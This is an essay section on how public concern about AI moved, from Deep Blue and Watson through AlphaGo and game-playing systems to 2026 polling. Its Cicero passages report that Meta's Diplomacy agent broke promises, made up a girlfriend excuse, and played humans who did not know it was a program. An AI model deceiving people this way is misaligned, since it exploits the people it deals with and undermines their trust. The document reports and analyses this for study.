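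Changes in concern among Democrats and Republicans also offset each other. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Concern among Republicans had been about 15 points higher than among Democrats in the earlier polls, according to Tech Brew (2025), but it fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

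By then the parties had only drawn level on Pew's question, but on another measure they switched places. Since April 2024 Jason Jones, one of the two researchers behind the AGI surveys, has paid eleven Americans a day to say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, updated June 2026) found that Republicans were more supportive than Democrats from December 2024 onwards. That was the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Jones suggests that people may view a powerful technology more favourably when their own party is in charge. If he is right, election results explain some of the change in concern about AI.

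Jones's daily figures also help to date a change that is barely visible in Pew's annual polls. Support for AI development rose slowly until 18 April 2025, give or take a month or so, and then fell more than twice as fast as it had risen. Other trackers followed a similar pattern. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, and YouGov's extinction question reached its low at the end of 2024. On these measures, Americans' opinion of AI improved for a year or more before it worsened, and it was still improving when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

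Jones's figures may somewhat exaggerate the later fall in support. His respondents are volunteers on Prolific, and only about 5% of them were 65 or older. He found that support fell faster among younger people, so a sample with so few older people will show a larger fall than occurred in the whole country. Even in this sample, average support was still positive in May 2026, at 0.46 on a scale from −3 to +3, down from 0.99 when he started.

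How much concern rose also depends on the starting point. The share of people who told YouGov they expected AI to have a negative effect on society was 42% in March 2024, half a year before o1, then dipped to 34% in December 2024 and climbed to 47% in June 2025. Measured from March, the rise is 5 points, which chance could just about explain once the weights are taken into account. Measuring from the December dip gives a 13-point rise, which makes the evidence that concern grew during the first months of the reasoning models look stronger than it is.

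Expectations about jobs have changed more clearly. The share of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over twenty years rose from 64% in August 2024, when Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults, to 71% in June 2026. This rise is about three times what chance could explain. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Most of the overall rise probably came in the last year of the period, because Gallup's equivalent figure fell to 73% in 2025 and then rose to 79% in 2026. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete also fell, from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, before rising to 30% in March 2026.

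General concern may have stayed at about half because many of the people who came to expect job losses were already "more concerned than excited." Pew's question doesn't measure how worried people are, so someone who moved from mild unease to real fear would give the same answer both times.

People may also have found reasons to dislike AI that have little to do with its capabilities. Jones invites his respondents to explain their answers, and the odds that an explanation mentions water or electricity have multiplied by more than six each year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed largely the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error, while opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49%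 to 61%. The survey of 1,300 people was evidently large enough to detect a large shift in opinion, and of these two measures, only opposition to local data centres shifted that much.

### Concern without priority

Even voters who expect the worst from AI rarely make it a political priority. In a poll conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, which Jain described for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of all voters did both. Roughly one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction therefore prioritized AI, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest. These ratios are rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little to do with whether a voter prioritized AI. Most of those who did prioritize it did not think extinction likely, so they must have had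 other reasons.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that such dangers stay theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain offers abortion as a precedent. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that had protected access to it, was unpopular in advance, but polls gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. He and Yank-Jacobs also note that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Their argument is reasonable, but the same numbers also fit another explanation. Telling a pollster that extinction is "likely" has no consequences for the respondent, and some of the 27% may not believe it in any sense that would affect what they do.

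Polls that let voters name an issue in their own words give similar results. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted a week after Jain's, 32% of voters named the economy as the most important issue and 10% named Iran. Climate had its own category, at 1%, but AI did not. Such categories can understate AI's importance to voters, because someone who fears losing work to a machine might answer "jobs", which the pollster would presumably count under the economy.

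### Asking about a single demonstration

Some polls seem to contradict the trackers. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and respond to what a camera showed it. Within days the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, had shown videos of the demonstration to 1,089 registered voters. The institute's *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch* reports that 57% said the demonstration made them more worried about the growth of AI, and 24% said it made them excited.

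The polls that followed showed no comparable rise. Pew found general concern at 51% that August, compared with 52% a year earlier. YouGov found extinction concern at 39% in March and 36% at the end of the year. Jones had begun his daily survey a month before the demonstration, and support for AI trended upward over its first year.

Part of the problem is that the AI Policy Institute asked people to report a change in their own feelings, right after they watched the video that was supposed to have caused it. A tracking poll instead asks people how they feel each time, and the pollster compares the answers. A person who was already uneasy about AI, and who has to choose between "more worried" and "excited", will naturally pick the first. The 57% result, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, is close to the share who tell Pew, without seeing any video, that they are more concerned than excited.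 The poll may therefore have measured an attitude people already had. The voters also disagreed about whether they had seen a leap, since 40% found the demonstration more impressive than they had expected and 38% found it less impressive.

Daniel Colson founded the institute to press for oversight of AI, and it says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion". That aim bears on which questions it chose to ask and which answers it put in the headline, though it is no reason to think the institute invented its numbers. In the same poll, it told voters that OpenAI had disbanded its team working on long-term risks before asking what they thought of the company.

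Both kinds of poll could be right if the videos worried the people who watched them but most Americans never saw them, which would explain why the national figures stayed flat. To test this, a pollster would have to show the videos to a random half of the sample, then ask everyone the same question about how they feel.

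## Deep Blue and Watson

Little polling exists on how the public reacted to the victories of IBM's Deep Blue and Watson, so the evidence comes from how the machines worked, how the press covered them and a few surveys that touched on the subject.

### How Deep Blue played

Chess programs look ahead by examining the opponent's possible replies to each move, then their own answers to those replies, and scoring each position they reach. The calculation assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +1 or 0. The program plays B because its worst score, 0, is better than A's, −5. If V(m, r) is the score after move m and reply r, the program picks the move m that maximizes min over r of V(m, r).

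The difficulty is the number of positions. Looking three moves ahead for each player means examining roughly a billion positions, according to *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga's (2007) thesis on the match and its aftermath. Six moves each would mean about a billion billion. But most of these positions do not matter. Once a program knows that move B guarantees at least 0, and finds that the first reply it examines to move A leads to −5, it can ignore every other reply to A.

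In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the machine they built for IBM. Its 30 general-purpose processors directed 480 chess-only chips, each able to search at least 2 million positions a second. The often-quoted speed of 200 million positions a second applies to quiet positions, and the average during the 1997 match was 126 million. At that average, Deep Blue could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes, typically covering every line of play to a depth of about six moves for each side and following the most forcing lines further.

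Deep Blue's chips scored a chess position by checking it for about 8,000 features and adding up the values of those they found. A rook, for example, was worth more on a central column than at the edge of the board, and less if an enemy pawn blocked its way. The team set most of these values by hand, with help from grandmasters. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996, and the team spent most of the time before the rematch improving the scoring.

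In the May 1997 rematch in Manhattan, Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws. In the sixth he made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned within about an hour, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½ to 2½.

The second game unsettled Kasparov most. Deep Blue passed up a short-term advantage for a quiet move that he thought only the world's best players could find. He later wrote of its "very human sense of danger", and during the match he suggested that a person might have intervened. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) attributed the move to a long search. The program had spent about fifteen minutes on it instead of the usual three, because its first choice looked worse the longer it searched. At least part of what looked like intuition to Kasparov also came from a hand-written scoring rule. Campbell and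 colleagues report that this rule, which gave a rook partial credit for standing behind a pawn that might soon capture something, was critical in the same game.

### A blow against humanity

Reporters treated the match as a contest. A spectator told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that it was like a basketball game between New York and Chicago. But much of the coverage presented Kasparov as humanity's representative. *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand" and called him the hope of humanity. In television reports collected in a documentary by the news organisation Retro Report, CBS told viewers to call his defeat "a blow against humanity", and ABC spoke of old fears that superhuman machines would crush the human spirit.

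The columnist Charles Krauthammer was the most alarmed. Hoekenga recounts that he titled his *Weekly Standard* article "Be Afraid" and compared Deep Blue to an ape that had just straightened its back and made its first arrow. Steven Levy of *Newsweek* had more ordinary complaints about computers, such as voicemail menus, Windows error messages and lost jobs. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the press had invented a technological monster and was playing on its audience's fear of the unknown.

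This coverage complicates two of the five explanations. If public concern about a leap matches the alarm in the news, Deep Blue should have caused at least a brief rise in concern, since the same reports used both the contest frame and the danger frame. The danger-story explanation has a similar problem, because journalists already had a story from decades of films about murderous machines, and they used it. But they had no plausible account of how a chess computer could hurt anybody, and Krauthammer's ape comparison was a prediction about Deep Blue's descendants.

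### Why the alarm did not last

Experts began to offer reassurance almost at once. Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's builders, told the Los Angeles Times during the match that the machine "just knows a few things about chess". Patrick Winston, who taught artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later told Retro Report that it processed information "much like a bulldozer processes gravel". Hoane's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu insisted that the only intelligence at the table was Kasparov's, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. Hsu saw the match as one outstanding man against the people who had programmed a machine, a description that gives those who accept it little reason to see the result as a defeat for humanity.

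Other critics pointed out that Deep Blue had no emotions, was not conscious and could not even move its own pieces. But a machine can be dangerous without having feelings, and it can replace workers without being conscious. The stronger objection is that Deep Blue could only play chess. All 8,000 of its features concerned the game, and its designers had built the scoring into the chips, so any other task would have required new hardware. The comedians David Letterman and Jay Leno made the same point in jokes about things it still could not do, such as jumping over a fence or going on a date.

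Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, looked back on this coverage as a strange cultural phenomenon. "Everybody rushed to reassuring pieces", he told Hoekenga. McDermott thought Deep Blue was a little bit intelligent and did not see why that should trouble anyone. His colleague David Gelernter believed the gap between people and machines would never close, because consciousness might depend on what the brain is made of.

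IBM had a commercial interest in keeping the public reaction to the match positive. It estimated that the match had brought it $500 million in free publicity, and its share price rose by more than $10. The company has presented the machine ever since as a triumph of computing with practical uses. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, credits the technology with helping to find new medicines, assess financial risk and search large databases. Kasparov demanded a ten-game, winner-take-all rematch. The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017) notes that he never got it and that Deep Blue never played another match. EBSCO suggests that IBM retired the machine because the company knew it could not improve on its position.

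IBM's decision to retire Deep Blue probably affected the public mood too. The Soviet Union launched a second satellite within a month of Sputnik, giving Americans reason to ask what would come next, but most people saw no such follow-up to Deep Blue. Experts also disputed the danger, and life went on as before. Because all of this happened in the same few months, it is impossible to say which factor did most to calm people, or how many had been worried.

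### What surveys can say about 1997

No known poll from 1996 or 1997 measured whether the matches made anyone afraid of AI. Pew Research Center's *Public Divided on Medicare Reforms* (1997) suggests how little the subject interested pollsters. In the third week of June, interviewers asked 1,000 adults how closely they had followed the past month's news, including the trial of the Oklahoma City bomber and the 25th anniversary of the Watergate break-in, but did not ask about the chess match, which had ended five weeks earlier.

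The closest thing to a tracking question was about jobs. According to GovAI's *Trend across time*, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. The question might have detected a change in how people saw office computers, but it would not have detected dread of a machine that could outthink a world champion, which Krauthammer wanted his readers to feel.

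The two polls on AI's overall effect, from 1987 and 2015, show that Americans became less hopeful without becoming much more fearful. The share expecting more harm than good barely changed, but Monmouth University Polling Institute found that the share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% to 11%, while the share expecting equal amounts of each grew from 29% to 43%. Deep Blue and Watson may have contributed to this shift, but personal computers, the internet and smartphones also spread during the same period.

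One survey did ask about Deep Blue by name, though only about its popularity. In 2000, IBM announced that the machine had become the first computer to receive a Q Score, a rating that advertisers use to judge the appeal of celebrities. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) reported that about half of the 1,200 Americans surveyed were familiar with Deep Blue. It scored 9, close to the radio host Howard Stern (10) and the interviewer Larry King (7), and far behind Mickey Mouse (44). The result suggests that three years after "a blow against humanity", Deep Blue was a familiar figure in popular culture. It had also recently appeared in an episode of the cartoon *Futurama*, alongside the vice president. The survey does not rule out fear, because people can enjoy a celebrity and still worry about what it stands for.

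### Watson on television

IBM's next public contest required a machine to deal with language. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, contestants must reply in the form of a question to clues that often contain puns or indirect references. Unlike a chess position, which has a fixed set of legal moves, a clue can be about anything.

Watson, which was not connected to the internet during the show, answered clues by producing many possible answers and testing them. It first worked out what kind of answer the clue required, such as a person or a city, then searched a large store of text for candidates. It looked for evidence supporting each candidate and scored the candidate using many separate methods, such as checking whether it was the right kind of thing or whether the dates fitted. It then combined the scores into one confidence level, using weights learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions. If its confidence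 in the best answer was high enough, it pressed the buzzer.

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants in the history of *Jeopardy!*. Viewers could see Watson's top three answers on screen, and some were very odd. A post on the forum MetaFilter, *So does Ken* (2011), pointed out that in a category about computer keys, Watson's top answer to one clue was "gpc", which is not a key. Mistakes like that may have made the machine less frightening, since no person who knew enough to win would have made them.

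The win attracted moderate attention. Pew Research Center (2011) began interviewing 1,001 adults the day after the last episode and found that 22% had heard a lot about it, 35% a little and 42% nothing at all. About as many (21%) had heard a lot about a possible shutdown of the federal government, and the uprising in Egypt was the story that most people followed most closely that week. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, an overview of old surveys, takes the Watson figures as a sign that awareness of AI "grew rapidly" in 2011, but a single poll cannot show growth. Watson's victory cannot have frightened the roughly four in ten Americans who had not heard about it in the days afterward.

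Pew did not ask the others whether it worried them, and no known poll did. The claim that Watson raised no lasting fear therefore rests on later surveys, which are imprecise evidence. In a 2015 Monmouth University Polling Institute survey, 33% of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI expected it to do more harm than good, compared with 51% of those who had heard nothing. Education explains some of this gap, since college graduates had heard more about AI and were also less pessimistic. Still, if watching machines like Watson had left people alarmed, one would expect to find them in the best-informed group.

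Watson is evidence against the view that a machine's command of language is enough to cause fear. It understood puns well enough to beat two champions and spoke its answers aloud to a national audience, yet nothing suggests that the public became more afraid. But Watson did not converse. It answered each clue in a few words, and the figures on the screen made it look like a calculator with general knowledge. Stewart's *Artificial intelligence birthday present* quotes the novelist Richard Powers, who asked in the *New York Times* whether Watson was answering questions at all or "just noticing statistical correlations in vast amounts of data". The case is much weaker evidence about how the public would react to a machine that can hold a conversation.

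### From lost games to lost jobs

The fear people did attach to Watson was about jobs, and Jennings helped to start it. In an essay for *Slate* that week, he compared himself and Rutter to factory workers replaced by robots. He called the two of them the first knowledge workers to lose out to the new thinking machines and expected others to follow. His tone was good-humoured, as it had been on the show, where he added a joke under his final answer welcoming "our new computer overlords".

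The story of machines replacing workers is much older than Watson. Hoekenga traces it to the legend of John Henry, a railway worker who raced a steam drill in the 1800s, won and died of the effort, and to the 1920s play *The Adding Machine*, in which a clerk murders the boss who replaces him with a machine. After Watson, people could tell the same story about lawyers, doctors and others who work with documents, which they couldn't do after Deep Blue because hardly anyone plays chess for a living.

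The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made the fullest case later that year in a short book, *Race Against the Machine* (2011). The American economy was growing again after the recession of 2008–09, but employment had been slow to recover, and they argued that computers were one reason. They wrote that machines were improving too fast for many workers and institutions to keep up, and cited Watson as one example of a computer with a skill that had recently seemed safe from automation. Yet the book was hopeful about the long run. It recommended that people learn to race with machines rather than against them, and pointed to chess, where teams of people and computers could then beat either one alone. Kasparov came to hold much the same view. In a 2017 talk, which Retro Report includes, he called the combination of human and machine "excellent, excellent news".

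Few Americans had personal experience of such losses when Watson won. In a 2008 survey cited by Marist Poll, 16% of full-time workers who used computers had heard of jobs at their own workplace being lost to computers or automation in the previous three years. By 2015, a Monmouth poll found that the expectation of job losses was widespread. Nobody can say how much of that was due to Watson, because there is no comparable figure from before 2011.

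People could worry about AI's effect on jobs without being concerned about AI in general. Inquirer Technology's *Artificial intelligence sparks hope, fear shows US poll* (2018) describes a Gallup survey in which 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, and 63% thought new technology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Even so, 79% took a mostly or very positive view of AI's effects. Many people evidently treated job loss as a worry about the economy rather than about AI more broadly.

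IBM preferred to talk about medicine, and soon after the broadcast it announced that it would adapt Watson to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. For years it promoted the system as an adviser on cancer. Richard Scherl, a computer scientist outside the company, suggested in a comment on the 2015 Monmouth poll that such technology could find drug interactions that a doctor or nurse would miss.

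Watson's results in medicine fell far short of expectations. Medical records are full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, and the right treatment is often a matter of judgement, whereas every *Jeopardy!* clue has one correct response. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent tens of millions of dollars on a Watson project and then shelved it. In 2022, IBM sold much of its health data business to an investment firm.

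These failures came too late to explain why people stayed calm in 2011, but they may help explain why fear did not build up afterwards. Anyone who had taken Jennings's warning seriously could see five years later that doctors still had their jobs and that the machine meant to assist them was struggling to do even that.

### When the machine can do it, it stops counting

Before computers could play chess well, many people thought that doing so required real intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped in 1949 that work on chess would help to solve more important problems. In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Garry Kasparov said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which he thought was impossible.

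Eight years later, a computer that could do none of those things beat the world champion. In a *Newsweek* passage that Hoekenga quotes, Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, wrote that supremacy at chess had turned out not to be "such a definitive element of being human". Hillis expected people to get used to conscious machines as well. Powers's question about Watson in 2011 followed the same pattern. Once a machine could answer quiz questions, it was natural to ask whether answering them had ever been a sign of understanding.

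People had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of broad intelligence after Deep Blue's victory, even though doing so can look like moving the goalposts. Kasparov had in effect predicted that a machine able to beat him would have such intelligence, and Deep Blue beat him without it. As Yudkowsky argued, however, people can explain away every later achievement in the same way, whether or not they are right to.

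The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for this reaction in experiments published as *The AI Effect* (2023). They asked people to rate how essential various attributes are to being human, including some that machines appear to share and others that seem distinctively human. Participants who had first read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than a comparison group did.

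Most people also learned about Deep Blue and Watson from the news, so the experiments are closer to what happened in 1997 and 2011 than laboratory studies usually are to public life. They do not show whether the change in ratings makes people calmer. Someone who decides that humour or love matters most may stop worrying about a computer that plays chess. But a person might also insist on those qualities because the news was unsettling, in which case the ratings would reflect concern rather than reduce it.

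When a machine is narrow, it is easier for people to concede the one ability it has mastered and still regard the others as uniquely human. After Deep Blue, people could concede chess but no other ability, including language. Watson could answer quiz questions, but people could still say that this was far from having ideas of its own to express.

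## Game-playing systems from AlphaGo to Cicero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul, and reporters there described a country in shock. South Koreans found this defeat much harder to accept than most people had found earlier defeats by machines at chess and quiz questions.

Go offers too many moves for the kind of search that Deep Blue relied on, and nobody had found a good way to score a position by hand. AlphaGo used two neural networks instead. One suggested promising moves, having learned from the games of strong human players and then from games against itself. The other estimated which side was winning. The program then searched ahead mostly along the suggested moves. When AlphaGo made a surprising move, its builders had no hand-written scoring rule to help explain it, as Deep Blue's builders did. That made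 it easier to credit the program with intuition, as Google's co-founder Sergey Brin did during the match.

### The shock in South Korea

Lee had predicted that he would win every game. The Korea Times (2016) counted more than 250 reporters at the venue, along with the mayor of Seoul, the science minister and senior politicians from two parties. After he lost, one Korean headline referred to AI's "horrifying evolution" and another to a spreading "phobia", according to AzVision's *How victory for Google* (2016), a repost of a *New Scientist* report from Seoul. Jeong Ahram, who covered Go for the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, told *New Scientist* that Koreans were afraid AI would destroy human history and culture. The Korea Herald's editorial *Reality check* described fears that AI would soon take over many intellectual jobs or even threaten humanity's existence, and called them overblown.

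For *Us vs. Them*, Oh and colleagues (2017) interviewed 22 people about how they had experienced the AlphaGo match and how their view of AI had changed. The participants tended to speak of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a person, and feared that it might one day return as a threat to their existence. Such interviews can show what a fear consists of, but 22 people are too few to show how common it was.

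The closest Korean poll was about the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for the merging of AI, robotics and other technologies that the World Economic Forum had popularised shortly before the match. SGGP's *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs* reports that 89.9% of 1,041 adults surveyed by the Korea Press Foundation in April 2017 expected it to shrink the job market, up 24.3 points in a year. The rise is hard to attribute to AlphaGo, because a survey one year earlier would have taken place around April 2016, some weeks after Lee's defeat. The increase therefore came after the shock, while politicians and companies were promoting the new label. As in the American polls, fear for jobs went together with general approval, since 82.6% still thought the revolution would benefit mankind.

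The South Korean government responded by promising one trillion won (about $840 million) over five years for AI research, and President Park Geun-hye set up a council to overhaul research and development, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. The science ministry also promised a plan for the wider effects of automation, according to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* Protection against harm came more slowly. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) calls the Korean approach "promote-first, regulate-later" and dates the first government initiative specifically on AI's social impact to December 2019.

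The Korea Herald's editorial turned the fear into an argument for investment. It told readers to worry less about AI and more about a state institute's estimate that Korea's AI technology scored 75 against 100 for the United States. Sputnik had a similar effect in Washington. An economist quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* said that by 2017 investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase".

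### Why the alarm was local

Go is a source of cultural pride in South Korea, and a year after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, Korea Exposé argued that the defeat had made AI personal. Lee was a national hero, he lost at home, and hardly anyone had expected it. *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) calls the match the first time all of Korean society witnessed the power of AI.

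Chinese press coverage complicates the cultural explanation. Go began in China, and Google reported that tens of millions of people there watched the games live, yet Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as no threat. However, the losing player was Korean, and China's champion, Ke Jie, did not lose to AlphaGo until the following year.

Outside Asia, the little polling that exists shows no sign of general alarm. Three days after the last game, YouGov (2016) told 5,018 British adults about the result and asked whether AI's possibilities made them more excited or afraid. No answer passed 37%. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) cites a British Science Association survey, published around the time of the match, which found that 36% feared AI would destroy humanity. The two questions are too different to show whether the match changed anyone's mind. If people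 were calm, restrained reporting was not the reason. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser complained of "near-apocalyptic hubris" in the news and, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, pointed out that one ranking placed Lee only fifth in the world.

Deep Blue's win had made chess seem a weaker test of intelligence, an example of what *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls the "ever-moving goalpost" of AI. Some Koreans drew the opposite conclusion about Go. Jeong said that people had not thought AI could be creative and now knew that it was. People who respect a game as an art may find it easier to raise their opinion of the machine than to devalue the game.

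The Korean case also counts against two explanations for why other leaps left people calm, namely that people could not use the systems themselves and that the systems did not speak fluently. Koreans could not use AlphaGo, and it did not talk, but it still alarmed them. Watching someone they admired lose to it seems to have been enough, at least for a while.

### StarCraft, Dota and poker

DeepMind's AlphaStar was one of three systems in 2019 that went beyond what AlphaGo could do. It played StarCraft II, a video game of building and commanding armies, and reached a rating above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, StarCraft II players see only part of the map and have to plan through thousands of actions. Much of the discussion of AlphaStar's first matches concerned fairness, because it could issue bursts of very precise commands and did not have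 to move a camera around the map as people do. Such complaints were common enough for *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) to review the fairness of contests between people and machines.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Its five players had to coordinate attacks and sometimes sacrifice one for the others. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none at a public event in San Francisco. It then played thousands of online games against the public and won more than 99% of them. But it could play with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so fans had good reason to see the win as limited.

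Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, played poker against five people at a time. It had to bluff by betting on weak hands often enough that opponents could not tell from its bets how strong its hand was. Over 10,000 hands, it won money from professionals at a rate the researchers judged too high to be luck. Pluribus only had to bluff at the right frequency and never had to persuade anyone in conversation, so its bluffing was less sinister than it sounds.

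No known poll covered any of the three, so their effect on public concern is unmeasured. They interested gamers, poker players and technology reporters, but few people outside esports could have named a member of OG, and none of the defeats had the national significance that Lee's had in South Korea.

### How Cicero negotiated

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then they all move at once. Players need allies to advance, but the rules don't require them to keep agreements.

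The usual training method, having a program play against itself, did not work for Diplomacy. With enough self-play, a program can in principle become unbeatable in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but where players must cooperate, it may settle on habits that make no sense to people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a self-taught program with superhuman results in two-player versions of the game did poorly with several human players, even when nobody could send messages.

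Meta's researchers built Cicero by combining a planner with a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in online games. The planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do, then chose a move for Cicero. For the player receiving the message, it picked the plausible move that would help Cicero most. The language model then wrote a message to fit this pair of moves, called an intent. If the plan needed a neighbour's support in Bulgaria, the message might ask for it and offer something in return. Filters then discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

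The planner predicted other players' moves by balancing their interests against human habit. In simplified form, it gave each possible move *a* a weight of τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ), where τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would make the move after such a conversation, Q(*a*) is what the move is worth to that player, and a larger λ gives habit more influence. Suppose 80% of people would keep a promise and 20% would break it, and breaking it is worth 0.1 more. The predicted chance of betrayal is then 40% if λ is 0.1 and nearly 100% if λ is 0.01.

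Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, in a game where an even share would be about 14%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players they were facing a program. No message during play suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Short, five-minute turns probably helped to hide its mistakes.

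### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based each message on the move Cicero planned to play when it wrote the message. To train it to infer the plans behind human messages, they used games in which the players seemed to have told the truth. Experts checked Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was not guided by planned moves.

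Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception*, a 2024 survey that presents Cicero as a leading example of learned deception. In one game they describe, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea and then assured England that it would help defend those waters. In another, after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Nobody had programmed these lies, and the critics argued that a system trained to win against people who deceive each other can learn to deceive too, whatever its makers intend.

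Both descriptions can be accurate, because the design tied each message only to Cicero's plan at that moment. Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, so a sincere promise could become false minutes later. Little discouraged it from breaking the promise, since its planning did not account for how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It also gave less weight to what the conversation implied when choosing its own move than when predicting other players' moves, in effect treating agreements as more binding on others than on itself.

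One of Cicero's filters removed messages that would lose it an advantage, such as a warning about which territory it was going to attack. Another was meant to catch messages that contradicted its plan, and caught 65% of them in a test. "Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of Cicero's individual messages but a poor one of how it treated other players. The girlfriend excuse is weaker evidence of strategy than the North Sea episode, because it looks like the sort of thing people type in online games.

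### Unnoticed warnings?

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper on Cicero, appeared online on 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT. Public discussion of Cicero had little time to develop before ChatGPT, which anyone could try, took most of the attention. Pew's poll that December found general concern about AI almost unchanged from a year earlier, but Pew did not ask respondents whether they had heard of Cicero. If few had, the result cannot show whether a machine that negotiates would worry them.

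Some people regard these systems as warnings that the public missed. Between them, the systems planned with incomplete information, worked as a team, bluffed, and persuaded strangers to form alliances. All of these skills would be useful to a machine working against people's interests, and Cicero used its skills on people who did not know it was an AI.

However, a game has fixed rules, a clear score and a limited set of moves, and none of these programs could do anything outside its own game. *Does AlphaGo Actually Play Go?*, a philosophical paper, proposes judging AI by both self-learning and generalisation, and all of these programs were weak at generalisation. Cicero could negotiate over territory in Diplomacy but not over the price of a car. Even within Diplomacy, Meta's researchers found that skill at the two-player version did not carry over to the full game.

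AlphaGo attracted public notice, at least in South Korea, but the general public largely overlooked the other systems. Cicero comes closest to being a warning, because it misled people in ordinary language while its makers were trying to keep it honest. That is evidence of how hard such behaviour is to prevent, even if the program posed no danger. The systems' abilities did not transfer beyond their games, which was a good reason not to fear them but a weaker reason to ignore the methods behind them. Noam Brown, who worked on both Pluribus and Cicero, later helped to develop OpenAI's o1, which applied the idea of planning before acting to problems far outside games.

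## AlphaFold and the image generators of 2022

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold beat about 100 research teams in a contest to work out the shapes of proteins. The contest had far more practical importance than Go, yet hardly anyone treated the result as a defeat for humanity. Two years later, programs that made pictures from written descriptions upset the people whose work they imitated, but general concern about AI did not change.

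### What it means to predict a protein's shape

A protein is a long chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quite easily, but to find the shape they usually have to fire X-rays at crystals of the protein or photograph frozen samples with an electron microscope, which is expensive and can take years. Predicting a protein's shape means using only the order of the amino acids to calculate where each one ends up.

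AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. If two positions far apart on the protein chain tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch when the protein folds, because a change at one spoils the fit unless the other changes too. The first version, from 2018, estimated distances between pairs of amino acids, then used a separate program to assemble a shape from them. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, a reprint of a *Nature* report from the day of the result, reports that the team could not push this method much further. The team then built a new network that accounted for the physical and geometric limits on folding and predicted the finished structure directly.

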